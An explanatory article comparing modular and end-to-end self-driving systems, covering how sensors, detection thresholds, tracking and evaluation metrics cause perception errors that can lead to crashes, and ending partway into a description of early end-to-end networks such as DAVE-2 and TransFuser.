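# Modular and end-to-end driving systems, and how perception errors lead to crashes

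## What does a self-driving system have to do between its sensors and its controls?

A self-driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle in place of a person. Some of these systems drive only while a human watches the road, and others drive with nobody behind the wheel. Both kinds have to turn a stream of sensor readings into a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake many times a second. Engineers build them in two broad ways. In a modular pipeline, they split the task into stages and decide what each stage passes to the next. In an end-to-end system, they train the whole path from sensor readings to driving together. The choice affects how a car comes to overlook a pedestrian or lose track of its lane, and how easily people can work out why afterwards.

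### One pedestrian, five stages

Suppose a car is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans 25 metres ahead. Braking hard on dry tarmac, at about 7 metres per second squared, the car needs v²/2a = 13.8 metres to stop. That leaves 11.2 metres, or 0.8 seconds, for everything the system must do before the brakes take effect.

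*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the work into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, and most of the field uses these or similar names.

Sensing collects the raw data but does not identify objects. When a pedestrian steps into view, the sensors record only a patch of pixels that differs from the previous frame and perhaps a few dozen laser returns from a spot that was empty a moment ago.

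Perception turns that data into an account of what is around the car, where it is and how it moves. In a modular pipeline the result is an object list giving each object's class, position, size and velocity. The velocity comes from linking detections of the same object over time. Here the new entry would read roughly: pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, 1.5 metres to the right of the car's path, moving left at 1.4 metres per second. Perception also has to find the lane markings, the drivable surface and the colour of any traffic light. The system needs the car's own position too, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a separate layer that finds it by matching sensor data against a stored map.

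Prediction estimates where other road users will go in the next few seconds. At a steady walk, this pedestrian will cover 2.5 metres in 1.8 seconds and be a metre inside the car's path when the car arrives. But people sometimes stop or jump back, so a prediction stage usually outputs several possible futures with a probability for each.

Planning then picks a path and a speed. The car could brake in its lane, or brake and steer left if nothing is coming the other way. The output is a trajectory that specifies where the car should be, and how fast it should be going, at each moment of the next few seconds. Control converts the trajectory into steering and brake commands, and keeps correcting them as the car drifts from the plan.

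Each stage relies on the output of the stage before it. If the pedestrian is missing from the object list, planning produces a trajectory suited to an empty road, and control follows it. Adding the pedestrian late can be nearly as bad. If the system takes 1.3 seconds instead of 0.8, the car is still doing about 35 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera records colour and texture, and is the only one of the three main sensors that can be used to read road signs or tell a red light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from apparent size, perspective, motion, or the difference between two views. If the software misjudges an object's size, it also misjudges its distance. Darkness, low sun and dirt on the lens degrade the image.

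Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 167 billionths of a second has hit something 25 metres away. Many thousands of these pulses produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Lidar works at night as well as by day because it supplies its own light. The points thin out with distance, so a person far down the road may appear as only a handful of them. Very dark surfaces return little light, and fog, spray and falling snow scatter the pulses. Lidar can also detect the shape of a traffic light but not its colour.

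Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through rain and fog far better than light does. Unlike the other two sensors in their usual form, it measures an object's speed towards or away from the car directly, from the change in frequency of the echo, without comparing successive readings. Its picture is coarse, though, so a pedestrian standing beside a van may merge into the van. The frequency change also registers only motion along the line between sensor and object, so someone walking straight across the road looks much like a stationary object on radar. Signs, bridges and manhole covers all produce stationary echoes, and designers of driver-assistance radar have often discounted such echoes to stop the car from braking unnecessarily.

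These weaknesses only partly overlap, which is the reason to combine camera, radar and lidar data into one estimate, a process called sensor fusion. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, uses all three sensors. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures geometry, cameras show what objects are, and radar measures velocity and works in heavy rain, fog or dust that blinds cameras. Waymo's cars also carry detailed maps, which provide additional information when visibility is poor.

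Tesla disagrees, and its cars drive on cameras alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez report the company's argument that cameras, with enough real driving data, can match a full set of sensors at a fraction of the price. They estimate that the hardware in a Waymo vehicle costs about ten times as much as that in a comparable Tesla. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, replied in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI cannot make up for what the sensors miss. That principle is hard to dispute, but how often it matters on the road is an empirical question, and both companies have a commercial stake in the answer.

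### From separate stages to one network

The modular pipeline is the older of the two designs in commercial use. Teams can build and replace its stages independently, and when something goes wrong, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the object list. But people have to decide in advance what the list contains. A box labelled "pedestrian" leaves out that the person is looking at a phone or turning round. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "there's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer."

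*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces a second drawback to the way engineers train the parts. They tune a detector for its average detection score over a large set of images, and a planner for safety and comfort. The detector's score doesn't reflect that missing a person at the kerb matters far more than missing one on the far pavement.

Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and outputs a plan, control commands, or both. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how a small change to any of the program's internal numbers would change its output. During training, the system proposes a path, and a formula measures the path's error, such as its distance from the path a good human driver took. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how every learned part of the system affected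 that error, back to the first layers that process the camera image, and each part is adjusted slightly to reduce it.

As Chen and colleagues point out, the definition of end-to-end driving does not require a single opaque network, so modular and end-to-end designs are better understood as the ends of a range. At one end, engineers build the stages separately and connect them through object lists and similar outputs. At the other, one network turns images into steering or a path, with no intermediate output that a person could readily inspect. Much recent work falls between the two. These systems keep recognisable perception, prediction and planning parts, which may still output boxes and lanes, but the parts pass each other richer learned signals and are trained together on the error in the final driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026)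 calls this "modular end-to-end" and gives the research systems MP3, UniAD and DiffStack as examples.

Modular and end-to-end systems differ in whether the driving error is used to train the neural networks inside them. The use of learned software instead of hand-written rules does not distinguish them, because modular pipelines have long used neural networks within their stages, especially for perception.

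Companies use "end-to-end" in different senses. Tesla and the British firm Wayve use it for a single large network that does the whole job. Waymo has used it in two senses within a year. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes "full end-to-end signal backpropagation" in a model that also outputs explicit objects, while its 2026 post warns against "pure" end-to-end designs, meaning networks that go straight from pixels to steering. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has argued that the term properly refers to a way of training. Understanding AI quotes Anguelov as saying, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." The same article points out that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and suggests that Wayve and Tesla may both be playing down how modular their systems are. Wayve has published little about what that component does, so this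 remains a guess, but it is a reason to read "end-to-end" in a company's presentation as a claim about training until the company shows more.

### Who has to catch the mistake

Architecture does not settle what happens when the car overlooks the pedestrian. That depends on whether a human is supposed to be watching.

A driver assistance system is one that a human must supervise at all times. It may only hold a lane on a motorway, or it may do nearly everything. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as doing all the driving to a chosen destination while the person in the driver's seat monitors it, ready to take over instantly, and remains responsible. That makes it Level 2 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation, however capable the software is, though marketers and some researchers call the most capable versions "L2++". With a driverless system, nobody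 in the car is responsible for the driving. Most driverless systems are Level 4, meaning that they need no human driver within their operating domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and light their makers designed them for. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions and the human must take over on request.

In the city street example, the supervised car's driver has little chance of correcting the error. People surprised by a hazard typically need a second or more to get a foot on the brake, and the whole margin was 0.8 seconds, so a driver who waits to see whether the car will react will brake too late. A driverless car has no driver to catch the error, so its makers must build that safeguard into the vehicle. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September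 2026, about five for every thousand miles. Remote staff can help a car that cannot determine how to proceed, but they cannot help in time when someone stepped into the road a second ago.

Companies disagree about whether a supervised driving system can be developed into one that needs no supervision. Tesla plans to improve its supervised software until it can drive without supervision. Waymo calls that path a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads the phrase as aimed at Tesla, though Waymo did not name the company.

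### From a Mercedes and an army-green idea to the robotaxi

Both designs are older than the self-driving industry. In Munich, Ernst Dickmanns and a team at the University of the Bundeswehr, working with Mercedes-Benz, built cars that drove by computer vision in distinct stages. Software found the road and other vehicles in the camera images, estimated their motion, and then worked out steering, throttle and brake commands. In 1995 their car, VaMP, drove from Munich to Copenhagen and back, more than 1,600 kilometres, at up to 180 km/h. It averaged 9 kilometres between human interventions, and its longest stretch without one was 158 kilometres. It had trouble with construction sites, among other things, because it had no model for them.

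At Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau had by then tried the opposite approach. ALVINN, developed in 1988 and first trained for the road in early 1989, was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 29 units. It took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a laser range image of 8 by 32 as input, and 45 of its output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road images, and it then steered a van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. Later versions learned from a person's driving in about ten minutes. This exposed a problem that has persisted in learned driving. A competent human stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of recovering from a drift towards the edge. To supply them, Pomerleau shifted each image sideways, five ways to the left and five to the right,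 and adjusted the steering to match.

The modular pipeline dominated for more than two decades afterward, including at Google, whose self-driving project began in 2009 and later became Waymo. The revival of learned driving is usually dated to 2016, when the chipmaker NVIDIA showed that a much larger network, DAVE-2, could steer a real car from camera images. DAVE-2 handled fairly simple roads, but Xu and colleagues note that these early single networks struggled with rare situations and unfamiliar places. Around 2021, researchers began adding more sensors and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Systems whose stages were trained jointly followed. In 2024, Tesla replaced the rule-based code in its supervised system with a single network in version 12.

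As of late 2026, most driverless rides in the United States use systems that fall between modular and end-to-end. Waymo, whose system has jointly trained parts but still represents objects explicitly, reached 14 cities in September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hubbard's figures from the state regulator show about 357,000 Waymo rides a week in California alone. Tesla, which uses cameras and what it describes as one network, has begun to offer driverless rides too. By August its taxis in Austin appeared to be running without supervision, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* compared Tesla's one million unsupervised miles with Waymo's 200 million. Tesla has a far larger presence in privately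 owned cars whose drivers must still watch the road, a market that Rivian, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz are also preparing to enter with end-to-end systems.

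## How does a modular pipeline see the road, and how do its errors reach the brakes?

In a modular pipeline, the planner receives a pedestrian who steps out from between two parked vans as one row in a table. Software builds that row in several steps, and at each step an engineer has chosen a setting that trades one kind of mistake for another. Most automated driving software still works this way. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular architecture that uses more and more AI inside its modules as the state of the art.

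### From a laser scan to an object list

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple driving pipeline built in CARLA, a widely used simulator. The researchers fitted it with 16 different detectors to see how each affected the driving. The pipeline uses a lidar that scans all round the car to find other road users, and it gets the lane and the state of the traffic lights from the simulator.

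The detector, a neural network, turns each scan into a set of boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a heading, a class such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score reflects how well the data match the labelled examples used in training. It can be read as a probability only after engineers calibrate it, which means checking scores against outcomes and correcting them so that, for example, 70% of boxes scored 0.7 are real objects.

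A detector usually produces far more boxes than there are objects, most of them with low scores. Schreier and colleagues discarded every box that scored below 0.3, their detection threshold, which is the confidence above which a system treats a possible object as real. Detectors also tend to draw several boxes around one object, so where two boxes overlapped by more than 20% (their shared area divided by the area they cover together), the software kept only the higher-scoring one. This rule can also delete the box around one of two people walking shoulder to shoulder.

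Tracking links the boxes over time. The tracker that Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) used in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* is a common design. It predicts where each known object should be in the new frame, assuming constant velocity, and pairs these predictions with the new boxes in the way that minimises the total distance between them. It never pairs a prediction with a box more than 2 metres away. It starts tracking an object after one detection and drops it after one second without any. Schreier and colleagues were stricter about new objects and passed one to the planner only after the software had tracked it through four consecutive frames.

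Each of these settings has a benefit and a drawback. The four-frame rule filters out phantoms that last only a frame or two, but at ten frames a second it takes 0.3 seconds from the first detection, more than a third of the 0.8 seconds available in the city street example. Remembering an unseen object for a second lets the system keep track of a pedestrian briefly hidden by a lamp post, but it also leaves a phantom in the road for a second after the detector has dropped it.

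The track also supplies the velocity. Schreier and colleagues divided the distance between an object's last two box centres by the time between them, a method that is very sensitive to small errors. If each centre is typically off by 10 centimetres along the direction of travel, the estimated speed at ten frames a second is typically off by √2 × 0.1 / 0.1, or 1.4 metres per second, which is as fast as the pedestrian walks. The tracker in Sadeghi and colleagues' system uses a Kalman filter, which blends each new measurement with the prediction from the steady-velocity model. This reduces the noise but adds lag, so when a pedestrian stops suddenly, the estimate still shows them moving for several frames.

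An object's class matters because prediction typically applies different models of movement to pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and planning leaves them different amounts of room. If the class keeps changing, a badly designed tracker may start a new track each time and lose the object's history, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

The pipeline also has to place each object in a lane. Lane detection software finds the painted lines in a camera image and fits a curve to each. Map matching compares kerbs, poles and other fixed features in the sensor data with a stored map, finds the position and heading at which they fit best, and then reads the lanes off the map. Both methods are sensitive to small errors in angle. If the car's estimated heading is wrong by one degree, a lane boundary 50 metres ahead shifts sideways by 0.9 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide,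 centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so that shift is enough to make a car parked in the next lane appear to stick out into this one. *EPSM* (2025) therefore proposes a safety score that covers object errors, lane errors and their interaction. On DeepAccident, a dataset built around accidents, the score identified dangerous errors that the usual scores missed.

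The planner works from the finished object list and does not go back to the scan. In Schreier and colleagues' system, the planner is a neural network that outputs a series of waypoints for the controller to follow.

### What the list leaves out

Thresholding discards uncertainty. Suppose a detector with well-calibrated scores gives a possible pedestrian a score of 0.28. With a threshold of 0.3, the object list is the same as for an empty street, although a sensible driver would ease off the accelerator for a 28% chance of a person in the road. The list often omits uncertainty about position too, giving a distance of 25 metres without indicating whether the true distance could be 21.

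Objects that fit no class can also drop out of the list. The nuScenes dataset, which many researchers use to train and compare detectors, has ten object categories, and a mattress or an overturned trailer is hard to fit into categories like these. Many pipelines add a map of free and occupied space to cover such objects, and Ullrich and colleagues include one in their description of the standard design. Gestures are harder to cover. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) note in *PEM* that an object's entry may include its brake lights, indicators or an activity such as crossing. But a police officer's raised palm gets into the list only if someone has created a field for it and collected labelled examples.

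Ullrich and colleagues illustrate the loss of context with two scenes in which perception finds much the same free space ahead. One is a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane, where the car can use the space. The other is a street beside a school just after lessons have ended, with a school bus waiting on the left and parked vehicles on the right. Children may run out between the parked vehicles, and the legal speed may be too fast.

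Information theory has a general result about this, the data-processing inequality. Let X be something the car needs to know, such as whether a child is about to run out. Let Y be all the data available to perception, including earlier frames and the map, and let Z be the object list. The software computes Z from Y alone, so Z can depend on X only by way of Y, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The inequality states that

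I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The inequality means that processing the data cannot add information about the road. The gap between its two sides, I(X;Y|Z), is the information about X that someone could still extract from the raw data after reading the list. If an object is missing from the list, no planner can recover it from the list alone. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, call perception an information boundary for this reason. They add that a planner can guard against missing or misplaced obstacles only by driving so cautiously that performance suffers.

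The inequality allows the gap to be zero, so it doesn't prove that the lost information matters. Most of the data in a camera image describes things like brickwork, clouds and shop fronts, and a list can omit these without losing anything the car needs. An end-to-end network is subject to the same limit, since each layer computes its output from the layer before, and it also discards nearly all of the picture on the way to a path. People choose what a modular pipeline discards, while an end-to-end network mostly learns what to discard by training on the driving error. A planner with limited training data may also be unable to use the extra information in millions of pixels, and may drive better from a tidy list. Only driving tests can therefore show how much a pipeline loses at its interface.

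### Six ways for the list to be wrong

Piazzoni and colleagues sort perception errors into detection failures, wrong classes, wrong measurements, and changes in any of these over time. Separating the effects of time gives six kinds of error that planners have to handle.

| Error | What the planner receives | Usual effect on the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No entry for something real | The car holds its speed, and its path may run through the object |
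| Late object | A correct entry, after a delay | Braking starts late and has to be harder |
| Flickering object | An entry that comes and goes | The car brakes and releases, and the speed estimate may restart each time |
| Misclassified object | The right place, the wrong class | The predicted movement is wrong, and so is the clearance |
| Misplaced object | The wrong position, size or speed | Braking comes too late or too early, or the object lands in the wrong lane |
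| False object | An entry for something that does not exist | Needless braking or swerving, with a risk of being hit from behind |

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, measured several of these effects in simulation. They were interested in objects that an attacker might place beside a road to fool a lidar, but they injected the errors directly into perception's output, so the results apply to any fault that produces the same errors. The simulated car's emergency braking system acted when the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell below 1.2 seconds.

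With accurate perception, the car never crashed while following another vehicle on a highway. When the vehicle ahead was missing from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. In these crashes, the vehicle had already reappeared, but the software treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Phantom objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and nearly three-quarters of those phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Overestimating distances by 20% delayed braking by half a second, while underestimating them made emergency braking 46.2% more frequent.

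These controllers were deliberately simple. A tracker that keeps objects in memory for a second, like the one Sadeghi and colleagues used, would bridge a gap of 0.4 seconds, so the percentages are a poor guide to how cars on sale would perform. Those cars are more likely to share the general pattern, in which missed objects led to crashes and phantom objects led to hard braking in front of following vehicles.

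Some perception errors have no effect. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that misclassifying an obstacle does no harm if the car stops for it anyway.

### What half a second costs

Several of these errors amount to a delay, and a delay converts easily into metres. A car that brakes steadily from speed v at a deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while stopping is v/2, so it travels v²/2a. At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) and a hard 7 metres per second squared, that is 70 metres. Before the brakes act, the car covers another v metres for every second of delay t, so the full distance is

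d = vt + v²/2a.

At this speed, each half second of delay adds 15.6 metres to the stopping distance. If the car has exactly the 70 metres it needs to brake to a stop and starts braking half a second late, it will still be doing √(2 × 7 × 15.6) = 14.8 metres per second, or 33 mph, when it reaches the obstacle.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the formula to calculate how hard a car must brake after a given delay. For a car travelling at speed v towards a stationary object at distance R, the required deceleration after a delay t is v²/(2(R − vt)). If a lorry is stopped 100 metres ahead of a car doing 70 mph, the car must brake at 4.9 m/s² with no delay, which is firm but ordinary braking. The required deceleration rises to 7.1 m/s² after a one-second delay and 13.1 m/s² after two seconds.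 The last figure is well above the 10 m/s² that the paper takes as the physical limit, so a crash is unavoidable unless the car can steer round the lorry.

### Setting the threshold

A lower detection threshold lets the system detect more real objects, and detect them sooner, but it also makes the system report more objects that aren't there. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm in one of every 10,000 frames would produce 3.6 false alarms an hour. On most drives, those would far outnumber real emergencies.

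Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more pedestrians. Suppose the detector also misses a given pedestrian in 10% of frames, and a higher threshold cuts false alarms tenfold, to one every three hours or so, but raises the miss rate to 25%. Runs of misses matter most, since five in a row at this frame rate delay detection by half a second. If frames are independent, the chance of five straight misses is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, at the lower threshold. At the higher one it is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, which is roughly a hundred times higher.

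In practice the frames are far from independent, because two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If dark clothing or low sun makes the detector miss someone in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. In Piazzoni and colleagues' model of perception, the chance of a miss therefore depends on whether the detector missed the same object in the previous frame. If the overall miss rate is still 10% but a miss follows a miss 80% of the time, the chance of five straight misses is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 1 in 24. That is some 4,000 times higher than if the frames were independent.

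Real detectors can make the same error for many seconds. In recordings from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset, Kaul and colleagues found that a well-known detector, BEVFusion, missed a vehicle almost directly ahead of the car for about 16 seconds. The detector was not driving the car, so the error put it in no danger. In nuScenes recordings, they found a phantom object that a tracking program kept 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. They estimate that braking for it would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second, from a speed of about 8.

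Runs like these also weaken the standard remedy for phantoms, waiting for confirmation. If false alarms were independent, requiring two consecutive frames would cut the rate from 3.6 an hour to one in about 2,800 hours. But a phantom that lasts 19 seconds would pass that test and any longer one that still left the car time to brake. Adding a different kind of sensor helps more, provided that the same conditions don't make both fail.

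Designers can also avoid basing the car's whole response on one number, for instance by having it slow gently for a doubtful object and brake hard only for a confirmed one. Ganiuly and colleagues tested a set of safeguards that included slowing down when detections became unstable, and found that the set reduced both collision risk and false emergency braking. The car can respond to a doubtful detection only if that detection passes the initial threshold.

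### Why a good average score can hide a crash

Researchers usually grade detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. As the confidence threshold for reporting an object falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all object classes. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to how accurately the detector measures the position, size, heading, velocity and a few other attributes of the objects it finds.

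Neither score takes into account where the car is going, so a harmless miss can count as much as a dangerous one. On two public datasets, Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined fell below the thresholds they had set for a critical error, so an average over all errors mostly reflects harmless ones. The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Liao and colleagues compare two equally inaccurate boxes for a truck ahead, one of which places the truck too far away. Both boxes get the same score on standard measures, although only that one could make the car stop late.

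Sadeghi and colleagues tested how good a perception score could be while the car still crashed. They took a simulated car with a tracker and a planner, and tuned it until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of realistic perception errors in each scenario. They then searched for errors that would make it crash. They hid each nearby vehicle in turn for a whole run and, where this caused a collision, found the shortest gap in detection that still caused one. Next, they restored detections at random and added small errors of position and heading, keeping any change that improved the perception score and still ended in a crash.

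In a left turn across oncoming traffic, a search for crashes found one in which perception missed the other car once in 390 opportunities and misplaced it by 6 centimetres on average. Perception's nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) in that crash was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the crashes the search found had scores above the 99th percentile of what the BEVFusion perception model achieves on real data. The errors clustered when the cars were close together, and some shifted the other car's detected position step by step, which misled the tracker. Following a car in a lane was more robust. In the crash with the fewest misses that the search found there, perception still missed the other vehicle 13% of the time and misplaced it by about half a metre on average.

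These searches looked for the worst case, so they don't show how often such errors occur. When the researchers disturbed the errors at random, most of the crashes soon disappeared, which suggests each dangerous combination is rare. But there may be very many such combinations, and Sadeghi and colleagues concede that nobody can currently calculate their total probability.

However, detectors with better average scores crashed less in two simulation studies. Schreier and colleagues tested their 16 detectors by driving 36 simulated routes in heavy traffic, then compared each detector's scores with its collisions. The correlation was 0.91 for NDS and 0.90 for average precision, where 1 is a perfect match. Liao and colleagues report correlations of 0.81 and 0.70, respectively, from the other study.

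The two findings are compatible because comparing detectors of quite different quality, in a simulator with enough collisions to count, is much easier than showing that a particular detector is safe enough to drive without supervision. In the left-turn crash, the detector missed one detection in 390, which barely changes an average score. Average scores are useful for ranking detectors during development, but they are weak evidence about rare crashes. Both studies also found that scores predict collisions better when they account for the car's own position. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.96. Liao and colleagues' score, which penalises boxes that fail to cover the near side of an object, reached 0.93.

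### Judging a detector by what it does to the plan

A more radical approach is to measure the effect of perception errors on the planner. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on recorded human driving. Given a list of objects, it outputs a probability for each 30-centimetre square of road that the car will be there at each moment over the next few seconds. They run it twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's. Their metric, PKL, adds up the differences between the two forecasts:

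PKL = Σ D(p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects)),

where the sum runs over the future moments and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfect detector scores zero. Overlooking a car in a distant car park barely changes the forecast and so costs almost nothing.

When PKL's designers deleted five vehicles from each scene, the PKL penalty grew if the missing vehicles were close or fast, while NDS hardly changed. The worst scene they found for a leading detector of the time contained a false detection directly in front of the car, which made the truck ahead seem to be reversing. They also showed people pairs of error patterns that NDS and PKL ranked differently and asked which pattern was more dangerous. Of 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking, though the comments suggest that some participants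 had not understood the task.

The main objection is that the result depends on the planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) argues that a planner trained on perfect object lists may have different priorities from one tuned to a real detector, and that a poor score is hard to interpret without investigating the planner's failures. It instead proposes measuring the error in an object's distance from the car, which needs no planner. Another risk is that if the planner wrongly ignores some kind of object, missing one won't lower the detector's score.

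Schreier and colleagues tested two simple planner-centred metrics, both based on how far the planned waypoints moved when detected objects replaced true ones. The metrics' correlations with collisions were 0.77 and 0.65, well below those of the ordinary scores. Neither metric was PKL, and the study used only one planner, so the result may not hold for all planner-centred metrics. These two may have done worse because they treat all changes of plan alike, so a detour into an empty lane counts as much as an equal shift towards a lorry.

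Kaul and colleagues score perception errors without a planner, using physical quantities that an engineer can interpret directly. They rate a missed object by the hardest braking it would have demanded at any moment during the miss, and a phantom object by the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. They recommend these scores for sorting through large numbers of errors, but not as a substitute for tests in which the system drives.

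### Testing the planner on realistic mistakes

Researchers often test planners on perfect information. *Patronus* (2026), a driving system that combines hand-written logic with a language model's reasoning, uses a simulator that gives it the exact position and speed of everything within 60 metres, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. The paper acknowledges that its scores are therefore an upper limit, and that safety thresholds chosen using noise-free data may be too tight for real sensors.

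Generating realistic camera images and lidar scans for every test would fix this, but it takes a great deal of computing. A perception error model needs less. It takes the true objects in a simulated scene and returns the list that a real perception system would probably have produced, including missed objects and misplaced boxes. Piazzoni and colleagues write the true world as W and the error as E. The planner receives W + E, and testers can observe how the car responds.

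Piazzoni and colleagues built their error model by running recorded nuScenes drives through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and comparing its output with the human labels. They grouped objects by position around the car, in zones of 30 degrees by 10 metres, and by four levels of visibility. For each combination, they estimated the typical errors in distance and bearing, and the chance that the software would miss an object, given whether it had detected the object in the previous frame. They then ran Apollo in a simulator with three versions of the model, based on the front camera alone, lidar alone, and all the sensors together.

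In 500 runs each with a jaywalking pedestrian, the car with the camera model came within a metre of the pedestrian 99.2% of the time, while the cars with the lidar model and the combined model never did. The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but in the wrong place, so the planner did not foresee a collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this. The result applies to one piece of open-source software and one front camera, and does not settle the wider argument about driving on cameras alone. The error model also leaves out false objects, because its designers defined errors only for objects that really exist. They regard the need to define each type of error explicitly as its main limitation.

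Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) built *EMPERROR*, a neural network that learns the errors of a whole scene together. Camera-based detectors often place several copies of one car at different depths along the same line of sight, which a model that treats each object separately cannot reproduce. They used the network to search for plausible errors that would make a planner trained on human driving choose a path into another road user. For one detector, the share of scenes with a planned collision rose from 3.4% to 6.2%. The errors responsible were no larger than the detector's ordinary ones. Many caused sudden braking, or made the car accelerate while the traffic around it was stationary.

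Those collisions occurred in three-second plans checked against recordings. A real car replans many times a second and might recover, so the experiment shows that the planner is fragile but not how often it would crash. The method also relies on errors that people can describe, such as a missing or misplaced box. Hanselmann and colleagues suggest extending it to the learned signals that jointly trained systems pass between their parts, where errors can't be described so simply.

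## How does an end-to-end system drive, and how much of the pipeline does it keep?

The first end-to-end driving systems turned camera images into steering angles with no intermediate step that a person could recognise. Later designs brought back much of the pipeline, first as a training aid and then as working parts of the network. The table lists four designs in chronological order.

| Design | Input | Output | Error that training reduces |
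|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regression (DAVE-2) | One camera image | A steering command | Difference from the human driver's steering |
| Auxiliary perception supervision (TransFuser) | Camera images, a lidar scan, a goal point | Four waypoints, plus boxes and maps | Distance from an expert's path, plus errors in the boxes and maps |
| Jointly trained stages (UniAD, VAD) | Images from cameras all round the car | A path, plus objects, lanes and predictions | Errors in the path and in every stage before it |
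| Vision-language-action models (EMMA, Alpamayo) | Camera images, the car's recent motion, a route instruction | A path, often with written reasoning | Errors in the path and in the text |

### From an image to a steering angle

DAVE-2, NVIDIA's 2016 network, took one image from a camera behind the windscreen and returned 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The radius becomes infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, collected about 72 hours of human driving and kept the stretches where the driver stayed in lane. They then adjusted the network's 250,000 parameters to reduce the squared difference between its steering command and the driver's.

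Although nobody had labelled roads for the network, the outline of an unpaved road stood out clearly when the researchers displayed the activity of the network's first layers. A picture of a forest produced mostly noise. The researchers acknowledged that nobody could cleanly separate the layers that found the road from the layers that steered.

On a typical drive in New Jersey, DAVE-2 steered the car about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. In simulation, the team counted each human takeover as six seconds of human driving, and at that rate 98% comes to about 12 takeovers an hour. DAVE-2 had no output for the brakes, so it could have responded to a pedestrian stepping out from between parked vans only by steering.

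Many later networks output a path instead of control commands. Chen and colleagues explain that predicting control commands step by step can make the car's movements discontinuous and ties the network to one vehicle's handling. A path extends further ahead and suits any car with a controller to follow it.

### Perception as a training aid

*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that drives in the CARLA simulator. The network receives images from three cameras, joined into one 132-degree view, and a lidar scan sorted into an overhead grid that reaches 32 metres ahead and 16 metres to each side. It also receives a goal point, which may be hundreds of metres away.

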